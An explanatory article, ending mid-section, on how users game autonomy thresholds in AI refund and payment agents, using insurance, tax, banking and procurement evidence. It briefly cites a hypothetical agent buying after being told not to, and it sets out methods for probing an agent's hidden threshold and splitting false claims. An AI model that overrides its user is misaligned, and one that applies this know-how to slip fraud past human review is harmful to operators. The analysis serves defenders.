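# How users learn to game autonomy thresholds in deployed AI agents

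## What an autonomy threshold is and how it is enforced

An autonomy threshold is a fixed limit, usually an amount of money, below which an AI agent can act alone. At or above the limit, a human must decide. For example, a shop might let its customer-service agent pay refunds of less than $200 and refer the rest to staff. People who deal with such an agent can learn the limit and keep their requests under it, much as they have long done with limits set by banks, insurers and tax authorities. There is little direct evidence on AI agents so far, and most of what researchers know about this behaviour comes from those older settings.

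*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment. The model is usually a large language model, which by itself can only produce text. It acts through tools, which are ordinary programs that look up an order, send an email or move money when the model's output calls for them. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) contrasts an agent with a chatbot. If a customer asks for a shirt under $30, a chatbot suggests one and waits, while an agent can use the customer's account to buy it. In Luitel's hypothetical case, the agent places the order even though the customer has told it not to buy.

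Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without a user's involvement. They argue that this choice is separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may have to ask before each step, and a weak one may run unattended on a narrow task. An autonomy threshold is one such choice, made by the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its limits. A user is anyone who makes requests of the agent. In a review, a human or a stricter check examines a request before or after the agent grants it. In an escalation, the agent passes a request to a human because the request reaches the threshold.

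### Why operators leave small matters to the agent

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs agents for other companies on a platform called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, and it advises them against having a person check every action. According to AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or lets a consequential decision slip through. AWS recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without anyone's involvement, medium-risk ones go ahead with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for a human's approval. Refunds are a little hard to classify, since a small refund has little impact but is hard to take back once the customer has the money, though in practice the amount usually determines how much oversight a refund gets.

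A reviewer needs roughly as long for a $20 request as for a $2,000 one, but the loss from a wrong decision grows with the amount. Suppose a review costs *c* and the operator should refuse a share *p* of requests. Paying a request for amount *x* without review then loses *p* × *x* on average, so a review that catches every bad request is worth its cost only when *x* is greater than *c*/*p*. If a review costs $6 and 3% of requests are bad, the break-even point is $200. This calculation assumes that *p* stays fixed, which may not hold if people change what they ask for once the threshold exists.

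Stripe, a payments company, documents the same reasoning in *Workflows use cases*, in an example of an automated workflow with no AI agent. When a charge triggers an early fraud warning, the workflow refunds it immediately if it is smaller than the fee the merchant would owe in a dispute. Otherwise, the workflow emails a staff member to investigate.

### One refund, from message to payment

Suppose a customer reports that a $150 coat arrived torn. The product page for Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, describes how it would handle such a claim. Fin retrieves the order from the shop's system and runs code to check that the customer is still within the return period, for instance 30 days. It asks for a description or photograph of the damage and can analyse the picture. If it confirms the damage and the refund is below the shop's threshold ($100 in the page's example), Fin issues the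 refund through Stripe. Above the threshold, it collects the same information and passes the case, with the full context, to a human. The coat would therefore go to a human at a shop with a $100 threshold, but Fin would refund it on its own if the threshold were $200.

The check happens after the model requests a refund and before any money is paid. The model cannot move money, so it proposes a call to the refund tool with an amount. On AWS's platform, a gateway intercepts that call before the tool runs. A sample rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* permits the call only if the authenticated caller has the refund agent role and the amount is less than $200, so a refund of exactly $200 is blocked.

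AWS's sample rule only blocks the larger refund, and the operator has to build escalation to a human separately. AWS recommends that the request for review describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far, so that the reviewer can decide quickly. It also recommends a time limit, after which the case passes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. Without a limit, an agent can stall indefinitely while its reviewers are away. A customer whose refund goes to review has to wait, even if the claim is valid.

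The rule only compares the refund amount with $200. In earlier steps, the agent judges whether the coat was really torn, relying on the customer's story and photograph. A user who wants money they are not owed doesn't need to get around the rule, because a false request for $190 complies with it.

### Limits in instructions and limits in code

Operators can put a threshold in one of two places, and the choice affects how users can get around it. The easier place is the agent's instructions, the plain-language text that the model receives with each conversation. Macha, a vendor of support agents, suggests telling the agent to process full refunds of up to $50 automatically, and to prepare the details of larger ones but leave them for a person to confirm. If the model doesn't follow that instruction, nothing else prevents it from issuing a $60 refund.

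That compliance is good but imperfect, and Amazon concedes that agents make serious mistakes even with careful prompting. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* tells operators to treat the model as an untrusted part of the system. A language model processes its operator's commands and a stranger's message as the same kind of text and does not reliably separate them. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands in a message or document, a technique called prompt injection. The model may also make mistakes without being attacked. AWS therefore concludes that the model "can't be responsible for enforcing its own constraints".

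The alternative is to enforce the limit in ordinary code outside the model. Programmers can write the check into the refund tool itself. AWS considers this more robust than instructions, but hard to audit once an operator has many tools, each with its own rule. AWS therefore sells a central gateway that checks every tool call passing through it against rules the operator writes in a policy language called Cedar. This service became generally available in March 2026, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability* (2026). Operators can also run the service in a mode that only logs the calls it would have blocked, so a rule can exist without being enforced.

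Many products mix the two. Intercom lets operators write most of a Fin procedure in plain language and add fixed if/else conditions where the paths differ sharply. It recommends code for strict rules such as eligibility checks.

When a threshold is set in the agent's instructions, a user can try to get past it by keeping the amount small or by talking the model into an exception. When it is enforced in code, persuasion no longer works, but keeping the amount small still does. InfoQ (2026) notes that Cedar gives the same answer to the same request every time, whatever happened before. Auditors value this consistency, but it also helps users work out where the limit is. Better enforcement therefore does little to prevent gaming that stays within the rules, and may push more users towards it.

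### What the limit covers, in documented systems

A threshold can apply to each action, to a session (one continuous stretch of interaction) or to a longer period such as a month. Cedar rules apply to each action because Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a $200 limit on refunds would allow three refunds of $150. Session and period limits are types of cumulative limit, which cap the total amount or number of a user's requests over some stretch of time. They require the system to keep a record of earlier requests.

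AWS has added cumulative rules to its checkpoint through Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a Dogwood rule can count earlier actions or add up their amounts within a window of at most 24 hours. The count covers only one session, though, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. A user could therefore get around a limit by splitting a large request into small ones and spreading them across sessions.

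AWS launched AgentCore Payments in preview in May 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* (2026). The service lets agents pay for online services and data as they work. It uses session limits for a different purpose, to keep a malfunctioning or misled agent from spending too much. The examples in AWS's *Create a payment session* set a budget of $100 for a session of 60 or 120 minutes. Once the agent has spent the budget or the time has run out, the system denies further payments. AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* allows sessions of 15 to 480 minutes and makes the budget optional, so an operator can set a time limit without a spending limit. TechInformed reports that developers set the budget before the agent runs and that, by AWS's account, the infrastructure enforces it. Strictly, this is a cap rather than an autonomy threshold, because the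 documented behavior is to refuse a payment over the budget, not to hand the decision to a human.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by shopping agents, lets the buyer set the limits through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. The buyer can approve each finished purchase, or approve conditions in advance and let the agent buy when something meets them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and buying two concert tickets while spending no more than $1,000. A merchant who is unsure about an order approved in advance can require the buyer to return and confirm it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires every party that checks a mandate to do so in deterministic code, even if it uses a language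 model for everything else.

AP2 also combines different kinds of limit in its *Payment Mandate*, which defines a range for a single payment, a total budget, and a rule for how often the agent may pay. The sample budget is $1,000, and the sample recurrence rule allows one payment a month, up to twelve times. To apply the budget, the verifier must add each new payment to what the agent has already spent under the same mandate. The page's sample mandate caps a single payment at $200, and the sample purchase under it costs $199.

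These figures come from documentation, so they show what kinds of limit the products support, not what any particular company has chosen. The German insurer Allianz has published a limit from a live system, Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025. It handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts off the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an invented customer, Laura, who claims AUD 250 after a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide. Seven agents share the work. A planner starts the process, a cyber agent oversees data security, and others check that Laura's policy covers spoiled food, that the weather records match the claim, and that nothing suggests fraud. A payout agent works out the amount. An audit agent then summarises all this for a human, who decides on the payment. The steps before that decision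 take less than five minutes.

Such claims used to take four days or more because, after a disaster, claims staff were busy with more serious losses. Allianz says that Nemo has cut processing and settlement time by 80%, though Allianz Australia (2026) describes a cut of around 80% only as a potential. Claims within the AUD 500 limit are handled faster, but a human still reviews them because Allianz never automates the payout decision. A claimant with AUD 540 of spoiled food might still prefer to claim AUD 490 to have the claim settled sooner. The protection that the final human review provides depends on how closely people read such summaries and approval prompts.

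### Who might game a threshold

The most obvious person to game a threshold is an outside customer who wants a refund or payout without human review. An employee who works through the operator's agent could also do it. AWS's sample rule grants access to the refund tool by role, so an employee with that role could approve a string of $190 refunds for friends. Employees may also have seen the rule, which outsiders can only infer.

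Either of them may leave the work to software. Feng and colleagues count AI systems as users whenever they make the initial request, and a customer's own agent could file claims with a shop's agent without a human on either side reading the exchange. PayPal warns merchants that they have little control over how bad actors deploy AI shopping agents, and suggests watching for rapid purchases, bulk orders placed within seconds and sudden spikes from one account. Watching for those signs would catch a careless agent, but not one that files a single plausible request a week.

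Sellers can also exploit a shopping agent's spending limit. A seller who learned that a buyer's agent may pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes would have a reason to charge $99. AP2 partly prevents this because the shopping agent sends the payment limits to the payment companies rather than to the merchant, and must disclose no more than each check needs. But the standard allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor, and such a merchant may see more.

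### A refund agent with a $200 threshold

In a hypothetical online shop, a refund agent pays any request below $200 by itself, and a human reviews every request of $200 or more before the shop pays. Code outside the model enforces the limit on each request separately, and the shop keeps no running total. If a reviewer finds that a request is false, the shop refuses it and closes the user's account, which is worth $1,000 to the user in stored credit, discounts and future convenience.

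A request for amount *x* has a review probability *a*(*x*), which is 0 when *x* is below $200 and 1 when *x* is $200 or more. The penalty *F* is what a user loses, beyond the request itself, when the shop catches a false request, so *F* = $1,000. In the simplest version, the reviewer recognises every false request. A user who makes a false request for $250 then certainly loses the account, while a false request for $190 brings in $190 with no risk of the penalty, because nobody reviews it.

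## Why a fixed threshold changes what people ask for

On average, a false request for amount *x* in the hypothetical shop is worth *x* − *a*(*x*) × (*x* + *F*), since a user whose request goes to review gets nothing and incurs the penalty. A false request for $199 is worth $199, and one for $200 is worth 200 − (200 + 1,000), or −$1,000. Asking for one more dollar leaves the user $1,199 worse off. Economists call this kind of jump a notch. If the chance of review instead rose gradually with the amount, a slightly larger request would be only slightly riskier, and users would have less reason to cluster their requests at any one amount.

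The jump is much smaller for an honest user, who only has to wait for the money. But a customer who is owed $205 may prefer to ask for $199 and get it now, so the threshold can also change honest requests, though probably only those close to it.

### Three ways to stay under the limit

A user can respond to a threshold by inflating a small claim, shrinking a large one, or splitting a large one into several that each fall below the limit (structuring).

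An inflated claim starts from a real loss. Suppose a parcel arrives with a broken lamp that cost $120. The customer reports the lamp and falsely adds that a $79 vase in the same parcel broke too. The claim comes to $199, the agent pays it, and the customer gains $79. Most of the story is true, and the photograph of the lamp is genuine. The agent can look up what each item cost in the shop's records, so the customer has to exaggerate something the records don't show, such as how many things broke.

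A user who wants more than the limit can reduce the claim to stay under it. Someone planning a false request for $250 is better off asking for $199, giving up $51 to avoid review. An honest customer who is owed $205 might also ask for $199, but that saves the shop $6.

Structuring lets the user keep the whole amount. Suppose a user bought four chairs at $150 each and falsely reports that all of them arrived broken. A single request for $600 would go to a human, but four requests for $150, one per chair, would all pass because the shop keeps no running total.

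Whether structuring is worth it depends on how much trouble each request takes. Let *k* be the dollar value of that trouble, covering the user's time, the invented story and the photograph. A single request for *x* is then worth *x* − *a*(*x*) × (*x* + *F*) − *k*, while *n* requests that all stay below the threshold are worth *x* − *n* × *k*. Structuring is better when the extra requests are less trouble than the expected loss from review, which means (*n* − 1) × *k* is less than *a*(*x*) × (*x* + *F*). For the chairs, that loss is $1,600, so making three extra requests would be better even at $500 of trouble each.

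But that comparison overstates the benefit of structuring, because the user could also report one chair and stop. Each further request has to bring in more than it costs to make, so *k* must be below $150. The cost per request also makes structuring less profitable when the threshold is lower. If the limit were $50 and the user could divide the claim freely, reaching $600 would take at least thirteen requests. At $20 of trouble each, they would cost $260, compared with $80 for four requests under the $200 limit. However, the shop would have to review many more honest requests.

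### Padding a genuine loss

Economists have measured claim inflation in car insurance, where the deductible gives drivers a reason to exaggerate. A deductible is the part of each loss that the driver pays, so a driver with a $500 deductible and a $2,000 repair receives $1,500. If the driver reports a $2,500 repair instead, the insurer pays the full $2,000. A higher deductible therefore makes exaggerating more tempting, especially for a driver who expects the insurer not to check.

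Dionne and Gagné (2001), in *Deductible Contracts Against Fraudulent Claims*, tested this on claims that drivers filed with twenty insurers in Quebec in 1992. Reported losses rise with the deductible even if everyone is honest, because a driver with a $500 deductible has no reason to report a $400 loss, while a driver with a $250 deductible does. To account for this, Dionne and Gagné estimated two equations together, one for the size of the reported loss and one for the unobserved amount above which a driver bothers to report a loss.

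According to a later review of this research, *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems* (Dionne, 2012), when nobody outside the car had witnessed the accident, drivers with a $500 deductible reported losses 24.6% to 31.8% higher than drivers with a $250 deductible. At the average reported loss of about $2,553, the difference was $628 to $812. The deductibles differ by only $250, so drivers who padded their claims seem to have aimed to make a profit as well as recover the deductible.

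When witnesses were likely, drivers who chose a $500 deductible didn't report significantly higher losses than other drivers. If they simply had costlier accidents, their reported losses should have been higher then too, because a driver choosing a policy can hardly know whether a future accident will have witnesses.

An insurer's scrutiny does not jump at $250 or $500, so this study can't show claims clustering below a limit. It does show people inflating real losses when nobody is likely to contradict them, and a refund agent that has only the customer's story and photograph is similarly unlikely to contradict a customer. A human reviewer may not do much better. Dionne's review cites an estimate that insurers detect only 33% of fraud when they audit. If the shop's reviewers caught one false request in three, a false request for $600 would be worth about $67 on average, even with every such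 request reviewed. Structuring would still be far more profitable, since four requests at $20 of trouble each would leave the user with $520.

The same two economists found a related pattern in car thefts, where the limit is a date rather than an amount. Some drivers buy an add-on that pays for a new car, instead of the old car's market value, if theirs is stolen within about two years of purchase. A driver gains most from a staged theft just before the add-on expires, when the car has lost the most value. Thefts of whole cars were associated with the add-on only when it was about to expire. If the cause were ordinary carelessness, such as leaving the car unlocked, the association should also have appeared earlier in the contract and in thefts of parts.

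### Reporting less to avoid scrutiny

Spain has a tax threshold that more closely resembles an autonomy threshold, because crossing it changes only how much scrutiny a company gets. Since 1995, the Large Taxpayers Unit has monitored companies with annual revenue above €6 million. Companies on either side of the limit face the same tax rates and file the same paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per company, and its auditors are better qualified and more experienced.

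Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied the accounts of 285,570 companies that reported revenue of between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They found bunching, an excess of companies just below €6 million and a shortage just above it, compared with a smooth curve estimating what companies would have reported without the limit. Companies in the affected range reduced their reported revenue by about €94,000 on average, or 1.6%. That average includes companies that did not respond to the limit. The companies that responded cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

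A company could stay below €6 million honestly by selling less, so the economists looked at what companies spent on materials and wages as a share of revenue. If companies had really cut production to avoid the auditors, those just below the limit would have been unusually productive for their size and needed less of both materials and labour. Both shares would then rise sharply as revenue crossed the limit. If companies had only hidden revenue, both shares would drop. The share for materials fell from almost 80% to 78%, while the share for wages rose from about 10% to 11%. This fits companies that hide revenue, overstate what they spend on materials and pay some wages off the books. The economists don't treat the pattern as proof of its cause, but a cut in production alone can't explain it.

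Companies also seem to have cared more about the auditors than about the tax rate. Spain taxed profits at a rate five percentage points lower for companies under a separate revenue limit, which changed over the years, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at that limit.

The response was strongest where auditors had the most records to check. In specialised construction, transport and metal manufacturing, companies sell mainly to other companies, and the buyers' records can expose a false figure. Average cuts in these industries were between €110,000 and €150,000. They were between €60,000 and €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels, whose cash sales leave little trace. An extra auditor is less likely to uncover tax evasion in restaurants, even though it may well be more common there.

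The same could happen with refunds. A dishonest user has more to fear from a reviewer who can check the courier's delivery photographs than from one who only rereads the chat. Better review of claims above $200 would then catch more of the false ones, but it would also give dishonest users a stronger reason to stay below $200. An operator that sees fewer false large claims after training its reviewers should check whether small claims have increased.

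### Splitting large sums

Some Spanish companies responded by structuring, moving part of their business into a new legal entity so that each entity reported less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez write that the Spanish tax agency has documented such cases, but they treat this evidence as anecdotal. Structuring is one possible reason why the excess of companies spreads out below €6 million instead of forming a single spike.

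Structuring is best known from the American rules on cash. The Department of Justice (2018) describes it as making a series of cash transactions below $10,000 in place of a single larger one to evade the reporting requirement. Congress passed what became known as the Bank Secrecy Act in October 1970 because, according to the IRS's *4.26.5 Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), people were reportedly bringing bags full of cash of doubtful origin into banks. The law required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000. A customer with $27,000 could try to avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000.

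The 1970 law made banks responsible for reporting. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 also targeted customers. It banned structuring, made money laundering a federal crime and added powers to confiscate property, according to a history published by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. *Money Laundering* (1990), a law-firm article, describes the series of changes to the Bank Secrecy Act as partly an attempt to keep up with loopholes. The Treasury also revised its own rules, in amendments first proposed in August 1986. These changed how firms had to report several cash transactions on the same day and added civil penalties for structuring, according to a notice from NASD, an association of American securities dealers.

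The limit is still $10,000, but FinCEN's *The Bank Secrecy Act* now describes it as a daily total, so three deposits of $9,000 on one day no longer avoid the report. The same deposits on three different days would stay under the limit, but spreading them out to avoid the report is structuring, which is illegal. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 in cash takings every evening has done nothing wrong, because it isn't trying to avoid the report. A shop could ban structuring in its terms of service, but it would have to distinguish a user who split up a false claim from one who really received four broken chairs.

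Because banks had to report every cash transaction above a fixed amount, by the 1990s they were also filing millions of reports, mostly on legitimate business. According to the IRS history, lawmakers then exempted more transactions from these reports and required banks to report suspicious transactions as well.

Customers split deposits even though crossing $10,000 only creates a record and the bank can still accept the money. A request that reaches an autonomy threshold has to wait for a human, who may refuse it, so users could have a stronger incentive to avoid it. But we can't tell from this history how many customers split their deposits, only that Congress thought the problem serious enough to legislate.

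There are better numbers for public purchasing. Many governments let officials make small purchases with little formality but require a competitive tender for larger ones. Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020) describes how officials at an air base in Zaragoza, Spain, had €49,000 for goods to renovate the kitchens, enough to require a tender, and split the purchase into contracts small enough to award directly. Civio counted more than 6,500 awards in the first seven months of 2019 that broke the rule against giving one company several small contracts that together exceed the limit (€15,000 or €40,000). Open Contracting Partnership's *Divide and conquer* cites a second Civio article, which found that almost 10% of contracts below the threshold were priced within €100 of it.

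A contract priced at €14,950 could be one piece of a larger purchase, or a single purchase that an official reduced to stay under the limit. In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) try to distinguish these cases using Colombian national government contracts from 2018 to March 2024. Officials there estimate the value of each purchase themselves, and two limits determine which of three kinds of auction they must hold. Larger purchases require more complex auctions. The limits depend on an agency's annual budget, so agencies of nearly the same size can face different ones. In 2019, for example, the lower limit was $7,112 for one category of agency and $11,000 for the next. By comparing such agencies, the economists could attribute the excess of contracts below each limit to that limit.

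Shrinking a purchase leaves the number of contracts unchanged and mostly affects purchases just above the limit, while splitting increases the number and can involve purchases far above the limit. Ivars and Olave Cruz also searched for contracts from one agency with similar types, dates, values and durations, which were likely to be pieces of the same purchase. They conclude that officials mainly shrank purchases at the lower limit and seem to have mainly split them at the higher one. In their model, this is because splitting means going through the trouble of an auction several times, which isn't worthwhile when each piece is small.

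This agrees with the calculation for the chairs, in which every extra request has to bring in more than it costs. For AI agents, this suggests that an operator with a $50 limit should mostly expect users to shrink their claims, while one with a $1,000 limit should worry more about structuring.

Colombia's limits were already in place when the data begin, but Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that created new limits, below which public bodies could choose in advance which companies to consider. Contracts bunched just below the new limits, clearly for construction and services and less clearly for goods. In some ways, officials are more like an employee using a refund agent than a customer using one, since they spend someone else's money and know the rules well.

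### Honest requests and people who do not respond

Most requests below $200 have nothing to do with the threshold. Many purchases cost less than that, and shops often charge $199, so honest refunds can cluster just below $200 even if nobody knows the limit exists. The Spanish and Colombian studies account for this by comparing what people reported with an estimate of what they would have reported without the limit. An operator that simply counts refunds between $190 and $199 has no such comparison and would suspect honest customers.

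Some people change what they do instead of lying about it. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2019) found that many US federal contracts bunched at the limit above which stricter rules apply. The extra scrutiny also led officials to abandon some purchases. In Colombia, officials who shrank a contract did pay less in the end, and Ivars and Olave Cruz found no fall in the number of bids and few other signs of harm. A refund threshold could have similar effects on honest customers. Some would accept a little less to avoid waiting, and others who are owed $230 might give up on the refund. The shop would save money in both cases, but the customers would be worse off, and the shop's fraud figures would not show the problem.

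Many people don't respond to a threshold even when they would gain by doing so. The two estimates for Spain imply that about two-thirds of the companies just above €6 million stayed there, although they could have avoided the stricter auditors by reporting slightly less revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez suggest several reasons. Hiding revenue may require a second set of books and employees who cooperate, and a company can lose business with partners who refuse to take part. Managers also differ in honesty and willingness to take risks. The data can't separate these reasons, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate of the share of honest companies.

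Insurance research also suggests that both the person and the incentive matter. Dionne's review describes a 2012 study by Huang, Tzeng and Wang of the same add-on for stolen cars, which found that owners who maintained their cars properly did not commit this kind of fraud. Another study in the review, from Taiwan, found that such fraud rose in recessions and fell when the economy grew. The formula for the refund example assumes a user who cares only about money, but such users may be a minority whose size changes with circumstances.

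Still, much of what held the Spanish companies back would not apply to someone dealing with a refund agent. The user doesn't need a second set of books or accomplices. Each attempt takes a few minutes of typing, or no time if the user's own software makes the request, so *k* could be close to zero. If so, a larger share of the people willing to cheat might do so with an AI agent than with a tax office, though for much smaller sums.

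However, an agent's threshold can be harder to game when users don't know what it is. Spanish companies, American bank customers and Colombian officials could all look up their limits in published rules. A shop doesn't have to publish its agent's threshold, and a user who doesn't know whether it is $50 or $200 can't tell whether a false request for $150 would fall below it.

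## How users find out where the threshold lies

In the hypothetical shop, a customer who asks for $150 and gets the money within seconds can conclude that the threshold is above $150. If the agent passes the case to an employee instead, the threshold is probably $150 or less. Users need no special access to learn this, because the shop has to respond to every request and the two responses look different.

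A delay is harder to interpret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three levels of approval much like those AWS recommends, with a short window (30 seconds, for example) in which someone can cancel a medium-risk action. In that design the agent's user gives approval rather than the operator's staff, but anyone affected by the agent's actions could still tell the levels apart by timing them. A refund that takes four hours has probably waited for a person to approve it, though the payment system may have been slow. Handovers can mislead too, since an agent might escalate a $90 request because the photograph was blurred.

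Users can also learn about the threshold from the agent's questions. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes an agent that questions physics students. The paper recommends no more than two follow-ups per question, plus one to settle the matter, partly because a long interrogation is itself a signal to the student. Similarly, a refund agent that asks for one photograph for an $80 claim and three for a $180 claim would reveal that it applies a stricter check starting somewhere between those amounts.

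If the operator has written the threshold into the agent's instructions, a user can sometimes get the agent to reveal it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, gives the example of a banking chatbot whose instructions contain a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. The guide advises developers not to treat instructions as secret. A model that never receives the number can't repeat it, but OWASP expects attackers to work out many of a system's rules anyway by using the system and watching the results.

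A user can benefit from knowing an autonomy threshold even when code enforces it. This makes thresholds an exception to OWASP's argument that the real risk is relying on the model to enforce a rule, not disclosing the rule.

The shop could hide which refunds a human reviewed by paying every approved refund after exactly one day. If its reviewers always finished in time, users could learn nothing about the threshold from a valid request. But customers would wait a day for refunds the agent could have sent at once, and speed is much of the reason for using an agent.

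### Searching for the limit

Suppose a user knows only that the threshold is fixed and lies somewhere between $0 and $500. The quickest way to find it is to repeatedly ask for the amount in the middle of the remaining range and discard the half that the response rules out. With the shop's $200 threshold, the first request is for $250 and goes to review, so the threshold can't be higher than $250. The agent pays the next two, for $125 and $187.50. The fourth, for $218.75, goes to review. After nine requests, the user knows that the threshold lies between $199.22 and $200.20.

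Each request halves the range, so nine requests narrow a $500 range to about $0.98. In general, narrowing a range of width *R* to *d* takes log₂(*R*/*d*) requests, rounded up. Going from $500 to $1,000 adds only one request, so a wider range offers little protection.

Reviews are the main drawback of this method. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, each request has an even chance of going to review, so a user should expect four or five reviews in nine requests. The example above has five. At the hypothetical shop, the first review would end the search for someone making false requests, because the reviewer would close the account. That user would have learned only that the threshold is no higher than $250.

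A more cautious user can start low and climb. Requests for $50, $100, $150 and $200 would locate the shop's threshold to within $50 and trigger only one review, and the agent would have paid out $300 along the way. Finding the exact threshold takes many more requests, up to 499 if the user climbs a dollar at a time from $1. A user willing to trigger two reviews needs at most 32, by taking large, gradually shrinking steps until the first review and then climbing in dollar steps from the last approved amount. With three reviews, 15 requests are enough.

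Few users need to know the threshold to the dollar. Operators tend to choose round numbers, and if the threshold must be a multiple of $50 up to $500, there are only ten possibilities and a user can find the right one in four requests. A user can also stop searching early and keep asking for an amount that has gone through without review. If the threshold is $200, someone who keeps asking for $150 gets only $49 less each time than someone who knows the exact limit.

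Users can probe a threshold most safely with valid requests. A household that orders often and returns the occasional broken item learns a little about the threshold from each refund, and loses only time if a request goes to review. Several households could share what they learn. A customer's own software agent could also find the threshold without anyone planning it, by recording how long each refund took and looking for the amount at which the wait gets much longer.

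This depends on the same amount always getting the same treatment. If the shop also reviewed some small requests at random, a single review would be much weaker evidence of where the threshold lies, and a user would have to repeat amounts to distinguish reviews triggered by the threshold from random ones.

### What the knowledge is worth

A user who believes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $500 would put the chance that the agent pays a request for *x* without review at 1 − *x*/500. If a false request that goes to review earns nothing but carries no other penalty, a false request for *x* is worth *x* × (1 − *x*/500) on average. This is highest at *x* = $250, where the user gets paid half the time and makes $125 on average.

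A user who knows the threshold asks for slightly less and always gets paid. The threshold averages $250, so the average payout is about $250 too. Knowing the threshold therefore adds about $125 to a single request, which is the most a user should pay for the information if they plan to use it once. Someone who plans to use it every month, or at several shops with the same agent and settings, should be willing to pay a lot more or search longer.

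If each reviewed request also carries a penalty *F* for the user, a blind request is worth *x* × (1 − *x*/500) − *F* × *x*/500. The best amount to ask for falls to (500 − *F*)/2, and its average value falls to (500 − *F*)²/2,000. The penalty doesn't affect an informed user, whose requests are never reviewed.

| Penalty *F* | Best blind request | Average value of that request | Average value if the user knows the threshold | Value added by knowing |
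|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $125 | $250 | $125 |
| $100 | $200 | $80 | $250 | $170 |
| $300 | $100 | $20 | $250 | $230 |
| $500 or more | none | $0 | $250 | $250 |

A penalty of $500 or more completely deters a user who cares only about money and doesn't know the threshold. The hypothetical shop's penalty is $1,000, so it should receive few false requests of any size while its threshold stays secret. If users learn the threshold, the penalty no longer deters false requests below $200. Harsher penalties therefore make knowing the threshold more valuable to a dishonest user, and make the shop more dependent on keeping it secret.

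These figures assume that reviewers recognise every false request. If they caught only one in three, as in the insurance estimate that Dionne cites, a blind user facing a $1,000 penalty would do best to ask for $250 again, and would make about $42 on average.

### Learning from other people

A user who learns the threshold from someone else doesn't have to search for it. Some of the best evidence on how such knowledge spreads comes from the earned income tax credit, an American tax refund for low-paid workers that goes mostly to parents. The refund grows with a family's earnings, levels off at a maximum ($3,050 for one child, in 2010 dollars) and then shrinks. Employers report wages to the tax authority, but nobody else systematically reports what the self-employed earn. A self-employed parent who knows the rules can therefore report the income at which the refund first reaches its maximum.

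Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, used this behaviour to map where people knew the rules. From the tax records of more than 75 million people between 1996 and 2009, they calculated the share of claimants with children in each area who had self-employment income and reported total earnings within $500 of that point. Each area was roughly the size of a city or a rural region. Audit data suggest that most of this bunching was misreporting.

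The share was 7.4% in Chicago and 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Nationally, it almost tripled between 1996 and 2009. In 1996 it was high in only a few places with many claimants, including southern Texas, New York City and Miami. High shares then spread across much of the country. The rules were public throughout, but few families knew how the credit worked. Chetty and colleagues cite interviews with 42 families, of whom 90% had heard of the credit but only two knew that they had to earn a certain amount to get the most from it.

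Areas might also differ because people in some are more willing to cheat. To test this, Chetty and colleagues followed 21.9 million people who moved between areas. When people moved from an area with average bunching to one with a lot of it, the share reporting the refund-maximising income rose by 1.9 percentage points within the first year, which closed about half of the gap with their new neighbours. Their refunds rose by about $150 on average.

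People who moved to areas with less bunching mostly kept what they had learned. A mover's refund rose by $60 for each percentage point by which bunching was higher in the new area than in the old one. It changed by only $6 for each point by which bunching was lower, and that change was not statistically significant. This is evidence against local attitudes to cheating as the cause, because moving to a more honest area should then have made people more honest. Differences between states in how often audits found misreported income also explained less than 1% of the variation in bunching.

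The best single predictor of bunching was how close together claimants lived. Dense and sparse areas had similar rates of bunching in 1996, but the rate then rose much faster in dense areas, presumably because claimants there had more people to learn from.

Claimants of the tax credit were aiming for a larger refund, whereas users who game an autonomy threshold are avoiding a reviewer. The knowledge probably spreads in the same way, though, since in both cases one person tells another which number to report. It may well spread faster for AI agents, because "Ask for less than $200" is much easier to remember than a tax schedule, and customers of an online shop can share it with strangers who live far away.

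### The Chase "glitch"

In late August 2024, videos spread on TikTok and other platforms of people celebrating with wads of cash from Chase bank machines. *The viral 'Chase bank glitch' is actually a crime* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) explains that customers wrote fake cheques, deposited them in their own accounts at cash machines, and withdrew money before the cheques bounced. Many posts presented this as free money caused by a technical fault, but the bank called it "fraud, plain and simple".

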